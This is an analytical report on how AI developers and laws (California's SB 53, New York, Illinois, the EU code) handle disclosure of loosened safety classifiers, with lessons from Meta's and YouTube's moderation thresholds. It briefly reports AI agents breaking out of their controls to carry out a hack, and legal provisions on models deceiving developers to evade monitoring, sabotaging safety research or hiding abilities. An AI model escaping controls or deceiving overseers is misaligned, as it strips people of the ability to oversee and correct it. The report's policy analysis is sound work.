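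There are probably more gaps of this kind. Anthropic said the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted it to a second failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Mowshowitz describes another failure from the August report, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several model generations.

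Anthropic closed the contractor gap in April, but the public did not learn of it until 14 August, about four months later. The rules allowed this delay because a failed safeguard does not trigger an early report.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a better trigger for reassessment. (The company has since published a newer Frontier Governance Framework.) Before OpenAI deploys a model with what it calls High capability in an area such as biology, its staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could contribute to severe harm, which safeguards address each path to harm, and how well they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. OpenAI has to reassess a deployment if its conditions change so much that the report no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples include letting customers fine-tune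 a model and releasing its weights, but a large loosening of a classifier seems to fit too.

OpenAI's trigger therefore depends on whether the argument for safety still holds, while Anthropic's depends on whether there is a new model. But the Safeguards Report is internal. OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it. It could loosen a classifier between launches and review the change carefully without telling anyone outside the company.

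OpenAI promises to publicly acknowledge a change in one case, when it lowers its own requirements because another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before lowering them, it must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic relies on internal approval in such situations. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

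Whether OpenAI's promise applies depends on its motive for a change, which outsiders can't observe. Suppose it raises a classifier's threshold because customers complain about false positives and are leaving for a more permissive rival. OpenAI would have to issue a statement if it described this as a response to a competitor, but not if it described it as a usability improvement. The same extra dangerous requests would get through either way. A rule based on the size of the change would be much easier to check.

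Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. After release, the company continues to update the safety case through red-teaming and new threat models, and it may update the safeguards too. Of the companies' frameworks, this one comes closest to treating safety as something a company must keep justifying throughout deployment. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities, but it makes no general promise to publish changes to its safeguards.

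Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 deals mainly with the decision to release a model. If a model could make a catastrophic outcome significantly more likely, Meta will hold the model back until the company has reduced the risk. This approach suited Meta when it was giving away its model weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without Meta's classifiers, and Meta cannot recalibrate the classifiers on downloaded copies. The framework offers little guidance for a model that Meta hosts itself and keeps adjusting.

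xAI set itself a number. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A number makes it possible to say clearly that a company has broken its rule, which Anthropic's "robust" does not. But it can also hide a large loosening. If a change raised the share of restricted queries answered from 1% to 4%, four times as many would get through and xAI would still meet its target. The number also depends entirely on which queries xAI puts in the test.

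### Promises a company can rewrite

Critics object that these duties are voluntary and that a company can revise them as soon as they become inconvenient. Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 update, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it dropped the much larger commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

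Mowshowitz expects this to continue. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he predicts that Anthropic or any other leading lab will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he objects that they do it too readily when a release is waiting, although the original idea was to agree in advance on what to do. He also thinks the labs will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it falls just short.

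Anthropic's main reply in its policy is that one company can't make the world safe by binding itself. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing development alone, but it hardly applies to disclosure. Publishing a classifier's old and new miss rates would not put Anthropic far behind its rivals, though it might embarrass the company or, if too detailed, help attackers.

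Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require, as Anthropic did when it announced the biology change at once. On 30 November 2026 it also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Hacking is outside the main risk categories in Anthropic's policy, so a company that did only what the policy required would probably have released the model on time. But people outside a company can't rely much on its goodwill, because they learn that a safeguard has been loosened only if the company decides to tell them.

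Anthropic's employees can report breaches anonymously, its board must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and an outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures help enforce the rules as written, but they can do little about a loosening that goes unreported for seven months, because that would not be a breach.

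Anthropic also agrees with its critics that voluntary promises are not enough. Its June proposal would require the largest developers to publish their test results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed principles for legislation and wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

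Anthropic could close the reporting gap without a new law. It already publishes every change to the policy's wording by the day the change takes effect, even when the change only corrects typos and formatting. It could promise to publish material changes to its safeguards on the same schedule by amending one clause.

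## What the law requires

California has turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

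California's SB 53 doesn't mention safeguard classifiers. Its only thresholds concern what a model can do or which models and companies the law covers. Whether changing a classifier triggers any duty therefore depends on how a court would read the law's more general wording.

### Which models and dangers California covers

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law doesn't cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power, and outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

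The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

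A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons clearly guards against such a risk. But a cyberattack in which a person directs the model step by step doesn't seem to fit the definition. Anthropic's looser cybersecurity safeguards of September 2026 were therefore probably largely outside SB 53, and they were also outside the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Changing the framework

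A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the phrase.

This duty applies to a classifier only if the company's framework is specific about it. Suppose one company promises in its framework to block at least 95% of known attacks, and another promises only "robust classifiers". Both then loosen their classifiers so that they block 90%. The first company must amend its framework and publicly justify the amendment, or it breaks the law. The second may have nothing to amend, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

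California may not be able to enforce the promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to report noteworthy changes to safeguards, because that policy may not count as the company's framework under SB 53. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025.

### Changing the model

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can put all this in a system card.

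On the most natural reading, replacing a classifier doesn't modify the model. The classifier is a separate system, and the law's examples of modification are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the model's own parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more permissive, so it would more plausibly need a new report than Fable 5 with a new biology classifier, even if both changes let the same number of dangerous requests through.

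One could argue for the broader reading because the law defines an AI model as a "system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and users reach Fable 5 only through its classifiers. On this reading, Anthropic deploys the whole system, and removing its protections substantially modifies it. No court has settled the question.

Companies could decide for themselves whether loosening a safeguard requires a new report, because SB 53 requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. A company could write that any material loosening of its safeguards counts, and the law would then hold it to that rule. If its rule instead covered only changes to the model's parameters, it could loosen its classifiers as often as it liked without publishing a new report.

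Even a new transparency report might not reveal much. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, but not a classifier's miss rate before and after the change. The report must list generally applicable restrictions on use, but the company doesn't have to correct that list if it later drops a restriction without substantially modifying the model.

### Failures that cause no harm

A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A classifier failure rarely qualifies. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, and misuse counts only if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm. The only incidents that count without harm are those in which a model deceives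 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, which was still open when SB 53 took effect, shows how much the law leaves out. Since Anthropic found no resulting harm, it would have had no incident to report. Giving contractors access to a model mainly to help develop it also doesn't count as deployment under the law. The closest requirement is to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't make clear whether work by outside contractors is internal use.

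In 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of their controls and carried out a hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. None of these events triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake not to cover such events.

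The law exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests, so the public won't see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

### Misleading statements, redactions and penalties

The ban on false statements may be SB 53's most important provision for recalibration, because it applies whether or not the company has modified a model or its framework. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

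Suppose a company truthfully reports that its biology classifier blocks 98% of known attacks, then loosens it until it blocks 90%. If the company repeats the 98% figure, it is probably breaking the law. If it leaves the old system card on its website, the answer is less clear, because the statement was true when the company made it. A dated card might protect the company, but an undated page that describes the safeguard in the present tense would be harder to defend. If a court treated outdated claims as misleading, companies would have to correct what they had published after a large loosening, but they would not have to give reasons for the change, and a company that had never published a figure would have nothing to correct.

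The good-faith exception limits how far the ban covers mistakes. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about the contractor gap when it published its inaccurate statement about exempt users in February 2026. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to make the statement without checking every route into the models.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It could therefore withhold an exact decision threshold or the wording of a successful jailbreak. The company would find it much harder to argue that the fact that it loosened a threshold is a trade secret.

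The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for classifiers, because outsiders can rarely tell when one starts to miss more of what it should catch. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who reports a lawful change to a threshold because they think it should have been public may not qualify.

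### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 was about what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

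OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

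The ambiguity helps OpenAI show that it acted in good faith, but also makes the framework less useful as a rule. Adding the autonomy condition to the framework itself might have required OpenAI to publish a justification for a material modification. Instead, OpenAI explained its reading in a safety report, which let it present the condition as what the framework had always meant. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so it remains unclear how much freedom a company has to interpret its own promises.

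### New York and Illinois

Lawmakers replaced much of the original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with text from California's law. The amended act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also has the same limit of 10^26 operations as California's law. New York is therefore likely to face the same argument over whether a classifier is part of a model.

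Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in their summary. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

New York also has an easier way to close the gap. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. For instance, it could require notice of any safeguard change that raises the miss rate by more than a set amount, without an amendment from the legislature. The act hasn't taken effect, so it's untested whether the office's powers extend that far.

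Illinois also followed California's model in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026, but also required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require such audits, which start in 2028. An auditor with access to internal test results might discover a loosened threshold that outsiders had missed, but the audit checks compliance, so a looser classifier would pass if the company's framework and the law both allowed it.

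### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit. A company can show that it complies by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined.

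The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to classifiers much more clearly than SB 53 does. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation, and it requires mitigations to be appropriate "along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). Signatories also accept that they need to keep assessing whether mitigations work.

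Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident, or evidence that the original assessment was wrong.

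A weaker classifier isn't among those examples, but it could easily meet the general test if the company's justification relied on the stronger classifier. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the report, the company must finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before making the change available. This is stricter than anything in SB 53. But the clause refers to a change to the model, so a company could argue that it may replace a classifier first and update the report afterwards.

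The company is also the first to judge whether an update is necessary. For its August biology change, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the smaller safety margin materially undermined its case. If it sincerely concluded that the better classifier made up for the smaller margin, it didn't have to make an update. The code partly limits this discretion by requiring updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but there are exceptions, including one for when the model itself hasn't changed.

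The AI Office gets an updated report within five business days, with a changelog and no redactions except those required by national security law. Signatories publish only a summary of the report and its updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers report directly to the public. A European regulator might therefore know exactly how much protection a classifier had lost without its users knowing about the change. The AI Act also gives users no general right to an explanation when a classifier blocks them, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for removing a user's post.

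The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision about a safeguard change, so nobody outside it knows how large a loss of protection it would consider material.

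### Documents and safeguards compared

| Law and change | What it triggers | Who hears | Deadline | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: material change to the framework | New version and justification | The public | 30 days | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, with an explanation |
| California: new classifier, same framework | Probably nothing, unless it counts as a substantial modification of the model | The public, if it counts | By the time of deployment | As above |
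| New York, from 2027: new classifier | Probably the same as in California, unless the regulator adds a rule | The public, if it counts | By the time of deployment | Probably much as in California |
| Illinois, from 2027: new classifier | Probably the same as in California; a compliance audit each year from 2028 | The public, if it counts; the auditor | By the time of deployment; yearly for the audit | Probably much as in California |
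| EU code: new classifier that materially undermines the safety argument | Updated Model Report | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | Before a deliberate change to the model; the AI Office within five business days of the update | Almost nothing from the AI Office; sensitive details from the public |

California's law is much clearer about requiring publication when a policy document changes than when the safeguard it describes changes. New York's and Illinois's laws probably share this weakness, since they copy so much from California's. The EU code comes closer to covering changes to the safeguard itself, but most of the disclosures it requires go to a regulator, not the public.

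CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws are converging on published safety frameworks. One reason is that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as California's legislature noted in SB 53, so legislators made an existing practice compulsory. Frameworks are also easy to regulate because anyone can compare two versions of a document, whereas comparing two classifiers requires dangerous test prompts and access to both systems.

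These difficulties and the number of small adjustments are good reasons not to regulate every one. But they don't explain why a company should have to justify a reworded promise within 30 days but not a large, measured loss of protection. SB 53 already uses "material" for frameworks and leaves companies to interpret it. The legislature could apply the same word to safeguards. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), a summary of the AI laws signed on 30 September, describes new rules on workplaces, healthcare, deepfakes and gene synthesis, but no duty to justify material changes to safeguards.

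### Bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026, and all three focus on whether a company may release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

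None of these main provisions clearly covers a classifier that a company loosens three months after release. If MONITOR's approval applied to a model together with its safeguards, a company might need fresh approval to weaken them. If it applied to the model alone, the company could pass the test with strict classifiers and relax them later. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 included "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the next assessment might reveal a loosening. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be well placed to notice one, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could close the gap in its own law in the meantime.

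## What content moderation shows about disclosing threshold changes

Social media companies have adjusted classifiers for longer than AI companies have, and they face the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Meta tightened its classifiers in October 2023 and loosened them in January 2025. YouTube tightened its classifiers in 2020 and disclosed the change much better than Meta did.

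### Meta lowers its thresholds

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and hateful material surged on Meta's platforms. Meta responded by lowering the classifier scores needed to trigger at least three kinds of action, but promptly announced only the mildest. On 13 October it said it would use a lower threshold than usual to stop recommending posts, as Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reported.

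The public learned of the second change from *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents. It revealed that Meta had made its filters for hateful comments stricter across the region, and then stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone. The third change, a lower threshold for removing posts, became public in December through the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

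| Action | Change | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping posts out of recommendations | Lower threshold, no figure given | Meta's announcement, 13 October |
| Hiding comments | From 80% to 40% in much of the Middle East, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories | The Wall Street Journal, 21 October |
| Removing posts | Lower thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza, no figure given | Oversight Board, 19 December |

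The percentages apply only to hiding comments. Meta normally hid a comment if its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules, according to a December 2023 letter from Senator Warren's office that quotes the Journal's figures. If those scores were accurate, one in five comments scoring exactly 80% would follow the rules, as would three in four scoring exactly 25%. Nobody outside Meta knows how far it lowered the thresholds for removing posts.

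Meta told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. But this meant Meta would hide a comment with a score of 30% if it came from Ramallah and show it if it came from Cairo. Meta's tools also didn't work well on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so the threshold was lowest where the scores were probably least reliable. Some employees objected that Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world.

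Both positions are reasonable, and outsiders could argue about them only because someone leaked the documents. An announcement that Meta was "tightening its filters in the region" would have been true but omitted what people disagreed about most.

### Totals that hide the threshold

Meta did publish totals, but readers could not learn anything about its thresholds from them. UPI (2023) reported that Meta had removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the three days after the attack, and Meta later gave a total of more than 2.2 million for the first nine days. The daily average fell slightly, from about 265,000 in the first three days to about 234,000 in the next six. The totals combine posts that Meta would have removed anyway, posts it removed only because the threshold was lower, and posts it left up behind a warning screen.

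US senator Elizabeth Warren asked Meta for the missing detail, including every occasion in the past five years when it had changed a moderation threshold for a particular country or territory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Senator demands answers from Meta over censorship of pro-Palestinian content*. Meta gave the total of 2.2 million in a six-page letter but declined to break it down by language or market, The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) reported. Without that breakdown, nobody could test the accusation of bias or Meta's denial.

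Human Rights Watch documented over 1,050 cases in October and November 2023 in which Meta took down or otherwise suppressed posts by Palestinians and their supporters. These cases are good evidence that wrongful removals happened, but they can't show how common such removals were or how many a higher threshold would have prevented.

BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* went further by using comparison groups. In the year after the attack, audience engagement fell by 77% on the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news organisations. It rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. Something evidently reduced engagement with the Palestinian pages, but the leaked change concerned Instagram comments, a different product, and Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. The BBC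 measured a large effect from outside but could not identify which setting had caused it.

### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but its wider recommendations are advisory. It decided two cases about the war in 12 days instead of the usual 90, according to Associated Press' *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* (2023).

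The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's classifier removed it in November as too graphic. The user appealed, but the system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. Meta restored the video with a warning screen only after the Board selected the case. The Board criticised Meta for relying on a classifier score for both decisions, without human review.

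The Board also thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake, but a score high enough to reject the appeal might also have been above the old threshold. Even with access to Meta's answers, the Board didn't establish whether the old threshold would have prevented the mistake. Meta could have checked by comparing the video's score with the old threshold.

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it found this one too broad. Meta had tried to limit the harm by not issuing "strikes", the penalties that can lead to account suspension, when it automatically removed copies of videos its staff had already judged. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient because people still couldn't share evidence of possible war crimes.

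The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision concerned a rule rather than a threshold. Meta had banned all footage showing identifiable hostages being captured. Around 20 October, it began to allow such footage from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review, if they shared it to inform people or condemn the attack. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and told the public on 5 December, more than six weeks after the first accounts received it. The initial exception resembles an AI company widening trusted access, because most users couldn't have noticed it from their own experience.

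The decision also revealed that Meta had lowered its removal thresholds for hate speech, incitement, and bullying, as well as for graphic content. These changes might have stayed secret if neither of the two users had appealed, or if the Board had picked other cases.

### A temporary change without an end date

Meta told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary. On 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it had still not restored them.

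By then the original reason for lowering the threshold had weakened. In October Meta feared that Hamas would broadcast killings and torture of hostages. The Board noted that the Gaza footage posted in November didn't present the same problem, and that ordinary people's videos had become more important because few journalists could enter Gaza. The lower threshold was probably doing less good and more harm than in October, but Meta had not committed to a date for reviewing the decision.

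Meta also did not clearly announce the end of the measures. After the Board's decisions, it said it would give no further updates because the Board had made no formal recommendations. In September 2024, Meta (2024) published an 11-page account of its human rights work on Israel and Palestine, covering the year to June 2024. In it, Meta described extra Hebrew moderators and better routing of Arabic posts but did not mention the thresholds. When the BBC asked about the measures for a December 2024 report, Meta said it had reversed them but did not say when.

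Meta could easily have set the change to expire after 30 days unless a named executive renewed it and gave a reason, and it could have published each renewal. AI companies also need end dates when they tighten a classifier to stop a new jailbreak. Otherwise, users can keep getting the extra false positives long after a better classifier has made the tighter threshold unnecessary. A temporary loosening needs an end date even more, because no blocked users will complain if the company forgets to reverse it.

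### Meta raises its thresholds

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a video that the company would loosen its content moderation. Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. It would also stop searching automatically for less serious violations and instead wait for users to report them. At the same time, it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender.

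Zuckerberg's main reason was that the filters removed too many harmless posts. He also described the recent US election as a cultural turning point towards free speech, which is a reason for changing the rules but not evidence about a classifier. He openly told viewers that the change would make Meta catch less harmful content. Anthropic made no comparable admission when it loosened its biology classifier in August 2026, though it may have had less to admit because it had also retrained the classifier.

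The civil-liberties group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta had acknowledged the mistakes of automated moderation, and hoped it would apply the lighter restrictions to everyone, not just to disputed topics in US politics. The Oversight Board was more critical, objecting in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, without saying publicly whether and how it had first assessed their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in some countries than others, especially those at war. Meta had publicly announced the changes and given reasons for them, but had provided no evidence that anyone had studied the likely harm.

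### What Meta's later figures can show

Meta has since published more about its mistakes than most companies do. It estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 were wrong. It also said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, partly by raising thresholds. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported a reduction of more than 75%.

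A fall in mistakes doesn't show that the classifiers got better, because Meta also removed fewer posts in many categories. A company that halves its removals at random will also halve its mistakes. Meta therefore added a more useful figure, precision, to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram worldwide. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

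Precision still leaves out everything the classifier misses. In this invented example, 1,000 posts break the rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 150 | 50 |
| Precision | 86% | 91% |

Mistaken removals fall by two thirds and precision rises, but the platform misses five times as many harmful posts. A company could publish the last two rows every quarter without revealing the increase in missed posts.

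Meta also publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of all views that went to content that broke its rules, based on a sample labeled by reviewers. After the January changes, Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged for most problems. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose by roughly 30% to 50%, to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused the company of presenting the results as a victory.

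The later figures for violent content on Facebook are harder to interpret.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and fewer mistaken removals |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people labelling samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
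| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share tripled in 18 months, but Meta changed how it measured during that time. Before the loosening, Meta had warned of a similar problem in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), when better-trained reviewers found more violations and so raised the measured prevalence. Meta could have separated the effect of the training from any real change in prevalence by having the newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company also planned to use AI in the measurement from the next report, which would make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

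The most informative entry is the fall of about a fifth at the end of 2025. Meta attributed it to an adjustment of its detection technology, so settings of this kind can have a large effect on what users see. But Meta didn't say what it had adjusted or how many more harmless posts it removed as a result.

Averages can also miss harm to a small group. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that threats and abuse against US lawmakers had risen on Meta's platforms after the company loosened moderation. A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. They could both be right, because comments about a few hundred politicians are a tiny share of billions of views. Meta had also relaxed its definition of hateful conduct, so some comments that once counted may no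 longer count. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that political anger grew for other reasons.

### YouTube accepts more mistakes

YouTube was more open about a large tightening of its moderation. In March 2020, when many of its human reviewers went home because of the pandemic, it warned that it would rely more on automated systems and would therefore remove some videos that broke no rules. It said it would generally not issue strikes for videos that no human had reviewed.

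In August it explained that it had chosen to accept lower accuracy, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where its removals more than tripled. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check would have left more harmful videos online. It expected more appeals, so it assigned extra staff to handle them. Its published figures show the effect of this decision.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
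|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

The success rate of appeals suggests that YouTube had started removing many more harmless videos. People appealed about 3% of removals in both periods, but they were twice as likely to win in the second. An increase in harmful uploads could have explained the number of removals, but the appeals data make it much less likely that this was the only cause. By September YouTube was bringing human reviewers back, citing the high number of mistaken removals.

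Appeals are a useful measure of false positives because users start them, so a company can't choose which cases to count. But they don't give the error rate. YouTube reinstated only 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second period, but users didn't appeal about 97% of the removals, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. The success rate of appeals also depends on who or what reviews them. If the classifier that removed a post also reviews the appeal, as in the Al-Shifa case, a low success rate may only show that the classifier gave the same result twice.

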